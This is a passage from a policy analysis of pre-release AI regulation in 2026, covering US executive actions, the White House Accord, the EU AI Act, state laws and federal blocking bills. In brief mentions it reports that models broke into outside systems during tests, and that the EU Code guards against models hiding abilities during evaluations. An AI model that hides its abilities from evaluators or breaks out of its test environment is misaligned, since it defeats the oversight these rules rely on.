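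Conner, who works for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that this "voluntary" system is licensing in practice. His fullest account, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, relies heavily on OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. The company said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

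In Conner's view, these steps together let the government set the standard, influence who gets a model early and decide when the public can have it, even though no single step amounts to licensing. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that the framework's design adds to this pressure. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to take part to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose which partners get early access, so taking part has commercial value. But the essay also acknowledges that the framework could become irrelevant.

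Conner goes too far when he calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's bar on licensing, because the bar applies only to section 3 and Lutnick used a different law. His practical claim is well supported for June and July, when two leading developers waited for the government's agreement before offering their best models to everyone. The claim is harder to assess for the period since August because the framework is secret. A formal licensing system would probably at least have a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

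### Political leverage and the case for early sight

A government that can delay a valuable product can use that power for other purposes. Conner imagines officials refusing to approve a model until the company changes the model's answers about politics. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. These cases are hypothetical, but under secret rules, outsiders would not find out if one occurred.

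The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that Fable 5 seriously frightened officials and suspected that they wanted to punish Anthropic.

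The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against that explanation. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the delay to GPT-5.6 that Anthropic was not being singled out. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The government could also have had both motives.

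Political disputes have affected CAISI too. Its previous director, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. A testing body has good reason to guard against conflicts of interest, but a strict rule would exclude many of the best candidates, because people who understand these models well have often worked for the companies that make them.

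The case for early access to models is simplest in computer security. If officials and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can use a model before attackers can, they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems first. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs.

Biological threats have fewer quick fixes, and thirty days is not long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Officials could still use the time to check the developer's judgement against classified information, warn companies that sell synthetic DNA, or argue for stronger filters. Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5 was close, so a second opinion from people with no stake in the launch would have been valuable.

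Many critics of the June halt want the government to have more formal power. Anthropic said on the day of the halt that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A commentary in War on the Rocks calls for the kind of body that the executive order disclaims, and warns that unpredictable interruptions push customers towards Chinese models. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

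### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed third-party evaluators in their companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

An evaluator who works inside a company could follow a model through training instead of first testing it a few weeks before launch. That would leave time for longer biological studies and might expose a dangerous ability before the company had set a release date. How well this worked would depend largely on whether evaluators could publish a finding without the company's permission, and on who could dismiss them.

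On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The White House task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

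The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on these dates:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce technical controls that monitor its models |
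| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under legal duties and professional standards that don't yet exist for AI.

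Unlike the executive order, the plans under the accord mention biology. The technical controls are to cover "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity", according to a White House statement quoted in the Russian state news report *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026). But their stated purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That purpose covers models that act on their own, such as one that breaks into a laboratory's computers. A model that answers a user's question about making a pathogen would not be accessing anything unexpectedly, so controls designed for that purpose could miss it.

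## What the law requires before release

Before a developer releases an AI model, the law can require it to publish its safety policy, test the model, submit to an audit, or show that the model meets a standard. California already requires developers to publish their safety policies, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU requires developers to test their models. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. China requires models to meet a standard, but that standard mostly concerns political and other unlawful content.

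### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, a figure also given in the compliance guide *GPAI models*. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add a model below that threshold.

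Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to what a model knows about biology. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A developer would therefore have to train a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Code World Model, on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold:

10²⁵ / (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹³

The American states set their threshold at 10²⁶, which would take ten times as much text to reach. Meta's model almost certainly falls below both thresholds, although it did about as well as human experts on SecureBio's three tests.

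Specialist biological tools can also fall outside the rules. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's abilities with the steps involved in creating a biological threat. It concludes that developers of such models should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but finds the Act's wording ambiguous about whether they are required to.

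Article 55 requires developers of covered models to perform "model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the ...". They must also conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these are risks that arise from a model's most powerful capabilities and could spread widely, including harm to public health, safety and security.

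Article 55 doesn't mention weapons or specify when the tests must happen. Both points appear in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law but that create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons, and recital 114 calls for evaluation "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. A developer that tested only for hacking, or only after release, would have trouble defending itself, but it could point out that Article 55 doesn't require weapons testing or testing before release.

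These duties also apply to open-weight models. The Act exempts free, open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that they have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta declined to in 2025.

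The part on dangerous capabilities is the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as a process that signatories repeat for each major decision, such as a release. In outline, the signatory must:

1. List the systemic risks its model could create. It must always consider four of them: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.
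2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
3. Decide whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has written into its own safety framework.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.
5. Send a report on the risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

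The second step addresses several weaknesses that make exam scores hard to trust. For example, signatories must match the elicitation effort of a realistic attacker and guard against a model that hides its abilities during a test. They must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code or they can't find anyone qualified. The first exception may suit developers of models that closely resemble existing ones, but it could also let several similar models through based on one outside evaluation.

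The third step amounts to a conditional ban on release, because a signatory promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. For CBRN weapons, the signatory must define acceptable risk using levels of capability and leave a margin for error, but it chooses the levels. The Code therefore gives some legal weight to thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2 without making them more precise. If Anthropic decides by its own criteria that a model falls just short of a threshold, the AI Office can dispute that decision but has no official threshold to check it against.

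A developer can launch a model without waiting for a reply to the report in the last step. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* tells companies to provide the report before the model goes on the market, but the Code allows them to send a short interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), demand corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as Gao (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Corrective measures can include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing the model or recalling it. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a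 developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million.

It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers before a model's release. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before they come out. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and an official has since described a narrower approach.

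After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the EU's AI Office asked both companies about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Some lawyers argued that the EU AI Act didn't cover models still being tested. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had so far only requested information, and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

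On that reading, the Commission couldn't stop the first release of a model that the developer had kept securely in-house, no matter how well the model could explain how to make a weapon. It would have to wait until the model was on the market. An order at that point would still cut off future users of a hosted model, but it couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

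The Commission may also struggle to act quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

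The AI Office is acquiring its own tests. In February 2026, it chose SecureBio to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI that will also monitor chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio (2026) lists Nemesys Insights, which helped run the trial with 527 participants, as another member. Officials could use such tests to check a developer's results, but the contract doesn't set a pass mark.

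### The discretion left over biology

The research organisation GovAI concluded in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) that these rules give developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. GovAI has a stake in better evaluations because it belongs to the group developing the office's tests, but its account fits what developers have published.

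GovAI's first criticism is that officials can't easily compare results, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Meta's and Reflection AI's chemistry scores have the same problem. Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols", but there is no agreed protocol for biology.

The second criticism is that evaluations have concentrated on the public version of a model and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. These programmes can change the risk considerably because they give users biological help that the public version would refuse. GovAI's first priority is for developers to evaluate them separately.

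Officials also know little about how developers monitor and respond to worrying findings, before or after release. GovAI wants developers to name a response for each capability threshold, which xAI, for example, doesn't do. It also wants them to report uplift in a standard format and publish evidence that their safeguards withstand biological misuse. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

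Developers should keep some discretion over how they test, because a protocol fixed in law would soon be too easy. A common reporting format would let them keep improving their tests while all describing the participants, comparison group and safeguards in the same way.

### A ban the EU did write

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems based on what they produce, namely realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a system capable of producing such material is banned only if the company intends it for that purpose, or if the company lacks adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes.

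A similar rule for weapons would prohibit releasing a model that could foreseeably give material help with a CBRN weapon and lacked adequate safeguards. The EU has no such rule. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice and 3% for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

Regulators can test an image generator by asking it for a prohibited image, but they can't tell as easily whether an answer about virology would help someone build a weapon. This makes the ban on images easier to enforce, though it doesn't explain why the EU left weapons to a general duty and a voluntary code.

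### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed very similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it with a ban on some releases, but the final version has no such ban. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

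The main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A model could do this by, for example, "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. California and Illinois use much the same definition.

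None of the three laws prescribes a test for dangerous knowledge. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under the framework, along with their results. A developer could comply by testing its model with either a multiple-choice exam or a laboratory trial.

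California legislators intended their frontier AI law to regulate lightly. An analysis for the State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a "foundational but limited" regime and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

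The laws still turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a developer's framework promises a particular biological test before every release, skipping the test breaks the law. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois.

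This gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises, since they can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a loose one. They can also change the framework, and all three laws give them 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. A company could revise a threshold two weeks before a launch, as Anthropic did with CB-2, and publish the required explanation two weeks after the launch.

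Developers can also publish the report on a new model on the day they release it, which leaves officials no time to review it first. Large developers must summarise the risks of their internal use of models for the state, usually every three months, and this is the only regular report that might reach officials earlier. It would cover a model that might evade its developer's control, but it might not cover one that might help a member of the public make a weapon, because that danger would begin only when the public could use the model.

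### What counts as already public

All three laws exclude risks from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). DLA Piper (2025) quotes this wording from SB 53, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois copied the exclusion from the other two laws.

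This exception is a legal version of the argument that everything a model outputs is already on the internet. It clearly covers a model that repeats a paragraph from a textbook. It is less clear whether it covers a model that collects facts from 50 papers, leaves out the dead ends and puts the rest in order. Each fact would be public, but the arrangement might not be available "in a substantially similar form" anywhere else. If a court took this view, the law would still address much of the concern that models shorten the search for dangerous information.

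Meta and Reflection AI both defended open-weight releases by comparing their models with others that people could already download. Under the state laws, another foundation model doesn't count as a public source, so this argument wouldn't qualify a model for the exclusion. A developer could still make the argument in its own framework, or claim that its model wouldn't contribute materially to any harm.

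### Filing and audits

From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law allows officials to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. The daily penalties add up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company that takes in more than $500 million.

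Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law doesn't require them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

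These conditions are stricter than anything the White House Accord is known to require of auditors. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a biological test it had promised, but wouldn't have to consider whether the test was any good. Because audits are annual, a model could also be on sale for months before an auditor looked at how the company had assessed it.

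The Illinois law's duty to publish a framework starts in 2028, but its duty to report on each new model has no separate start date and so seems to start in 2027. For a year, the law will apparently require developers to summarise assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require them to have. Most developers will already have one because of California's law.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

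China has the clearest power to block a release. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators test chatbots themselves and allow a public launch only after registering the service.

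A national standard from 2025 sets numerical pass marks for the process. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate set of questions that it should decline. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it reflects what regulators expect.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of privacy. It does not list chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though questions about terrorism could overlap with that topic. Because the standard tests replies and refusals, a model that contains detailed information about pathogens could also pass. The measures apply to services for the public in China, so they don't clearly cover publishing a model's weights for others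 to run.

In the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, issued in September 2025, Chinese standards bodies warn that people could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. But the framework is guidance and doesn't require developers to pass a CBRN test.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computation threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. This duty is closer to the EU's approach than to California's. The Act doesn't single out weapons or set a standard that models must pass. The ministry can order a company to stop breaking the law, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first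 year.

The United Kingdom has no law that requires a developer to test a model for dangerous information. The government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. The AI Security Institute tests models only if developers agree. Britain's criminal laws against developing biological and chemical weapons could apply to a person who used a model to make one, but they don't require anyone to test the model beforehand.

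### Does any law require the assessment?

The EU requires developers to assess their largest models for dangerous information. Article 55 of the AI Act makes them evaluate these models for systemic risks, which almost certainly include help with biological weapons. South Korea's general duty to assess risk probably covers dangerous information too, though less explicitly.

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test AI models for dangerous information before release. President Trump's executive order sets up only a voluntary process, focused on hacking risks. Some state laws require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk and to report what they found. This puts some pressure on companies to test, but the laws let them choose the tests.

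No jurisdiction in the table has a law that names a CBRN knowledge test models must take, sets a score or level of uplift they must stay below, or automatically bans the release of a model that exceeds such a limit.

| Jurisdiction | Test required | By whom | Standard to pass | Power to block | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for systemic risks; the Code names CBRN | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code | None in law; signatories set their own criteria | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall, mainly after release | Duties: 2 August 2025; enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
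| California | No; developer must publish its methods and results | Developer | None | None | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | No; as in California | Developer | None | Only for failing to file a statement or pay costs | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | No; as in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Developer and independent auditor | None | Only for failing to file a statement or pay costs | Filing: 1 January 2027; framework and audits: 1 January 2028 |
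| United States (federal) | No; voluntary testing | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement | None | None specific to AI; officials used export controls in June 2026 | None |
| China | Yes, mainly for unlawful content | Developer, then regulators | 90% acceptable answers and 95% refusals, not specific to CBRN | Yes, for services to the public | August 2023 |
| South Korea | General risk assessment | Developer | None | Ministry can order a company to stop a violation | 22 January 2026 |
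| United Kingdom | No; voluntary testing | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None | None | None |

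## How a power to block a release would work

Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill that would have banned the release of some dangerous AI models, but neither ban became law. Most of the federal proposals since then would instead let an official or a judge block the release of a particular model. They differ most over how much danger the government must show, and whether it must do so before or after blocking the release.

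### Two state bans that failed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, and some modified versions of them. It barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The bill didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could already get elsewhere.

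Under the bill, each developer would have judged the risk itself, without an official approving its models in advance, and the state's attorney general could have sued if he disagreed. The bill didn't define "unreasonable" by a test score or an amount of uplift, so a developer couldn't have been sure beforehand what a court would decide.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. He objected in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models. The first objection is fair, since biology tools like ESM3 fall far below the threshold, but it is a reason to cover more models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of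 10²⁶ but has no ban, so his objection to singling out large models can't by itself explain the veto.

The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by a model committing crimes on its own. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

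Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with wording from California's new law and removed the ban. Hochul said she wanted the two states to have a common standard. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against the stricter version.

### An invented model

A hypothetical example makes it easier to compare these bans with the federal proposals. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 200 million hours on a chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and would cost roughly $400 million at $2 an hour. The company earned $2 billion last year, nearly all of it from AI. Over the past three years, it has earned $3 billion and spent $4 billion on AI development.

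The model scores as well as expert virologists on exams like the Virology Capabilities Test. Nobody has run a trial large enough to show whether it helps novices. The company plans to offer it as a hosted service with filters on dangerous biology.

Under either state ban, the company's lawyers would have had to guess whether a court would call the risk unreasonable. The exam scores would have counted against the company, while the filters and the lack of proven uplift would have counted in its favour.

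### The federal proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since.

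Two other bills have a similar purpose. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says it is still in committee.

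Anthropic has also given members of Congress its own draft, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Models covered | What would block a release | Who decides | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer doesn't take part in federal testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day, with no maximum |
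| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million from such systems | Government considers the model too dangerous | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, from companies earning over $500 million a year from AI or spending over $1 billion a year on AI research | Near-term risk of mass harm | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported |
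| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" systems | No federal approval, or a banned ability | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

Three of the five use computation or its cost to define which models they cover, and Anthropic's draft also uses size. The threshold of 10²⁶ goes back at least to the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an earlier Senate bill that would have set up a federal safety review office. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, those models would fall outside the law.

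A draft bill that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in July defines AI systems by what they can do, and includes those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. That wording could cover small biology models and models whose refusals a user could remove. But a developer would have to test its model thoroughly to find out whether the law applied to it.

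### A duty to take part in testing

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, nobody could deploy a model above the threshold without taking part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. On request, the developer would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights. Publishing a model as open source would count as deploying it.

The bill resembles a licensing system but sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would test the model, give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. Developers would be legally required to take part, but one that received an alarming report would not be breaking the law. Some reporters nevertheless described the system as licensing. PYMNTS, citing Axios, reported that developers couldn't deploy a model until it met criteria set by the programme, and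 Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals".

The invented company could therefore enrol, hand over its weights, learn that its model was worryingly good at virology and release it anyway. It is less clear whether the company would have to wait for the tests to finish. If it did, a slow department might delay the release for months without finding anything wrong, because the bill sets no time limit for the tests and no appeal procedure. The company could probably sue over the delay under general administrative law. If it released the model without taking part, it would owe at least $365 million a year, or 18% of its revenue.

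The programme would mainly gather evidence. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a recommendation for a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include weaponization by foreign adversaries and terrorist organisations. The bill doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons by name.

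### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed blocking power of these proposals. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue, including the invented company.

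But the Secretary might not find out about the model in time. The bill's closest supervision applies only to "very large" developers, which have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. They must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to report on them at least every six months. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

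The invented company is too small to need a verifier. Even if it had earned $2 billion in each of the past three years, its spending would be too low. It would have to publish its test results by the time it released the model, so the Secretary might first see the virology scores on launch day. Officials would probably need one of CAISI's voluntary agreements to see them sooner.

Verifiers would also apply a different standard from the Secretary's. They would consider whether the company had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, whereas the Secretary would not have to consider benefits. In principle, the Secretary could therefore block a model that does more good than harm. But unless the danger was imminent, the Secretary could not block a model even if it does more harm than good.

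An emergency order would start as a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. The table shows the longest timetable the bill allows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
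| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that requested a hearing immediately would get a decision by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding with reasons. Each renewal would require a new finding and last at most 90 days.

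The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing and must show the developer all the information behind the order. But the standard is "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define, and the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, so the Secretary could block a release for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge.

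A federal court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, but only for errors such as the Secretary acting arbitrarily or breaking the law. A judge would consider whether the Secretary had reasoned sensibly from the evidence, and could uphold an order they personally thought mistaken. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

The bill encourages technical evidence but doesn't always require it. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing a risk, a final order must include an assessment that uses them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them an order doesn't need an assessment.

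The Secretary's order could block a release entirely, limit the model to certain users or uses, or allow it only with specified safeguards. The invented company, for example, might have to keep its biology filters on for the general public and offer unfiltered access only to vetted laboratories. The order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary excluded them.

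The Secretary would have to give Congress a copy of the order within three days, including the conditions for lifting it. Such a copy would have answered several of the questions that House members sent Howard Lutnick after he halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. That halt lasted 18 days, but a provisional order could have lasted longer, and no court could have reviewed it.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If they tried another way, the developer could sue. This rule might not have prevented the June halt, because Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A future Secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing could give a similar reason.

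### A broader power to shut models down

The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials more discretion. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow down or shut off models it considers too dangerous. The department could match its response to the threat, for example by throttling a model's abilities, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's office.

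The invented company would be big enough for this bill to cover if its older models used as much computing as its new one. If they didn't, it would have no revenue from covered systems before the launch, and the bill might not apply until the new model had earned $500 million. The bill mainly concerns models already running, since it requires companies to be able to stop a model and cut off its users. It would be more useful for withdrawing a dangerous model than for preventing its release.

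### Going to a judge first

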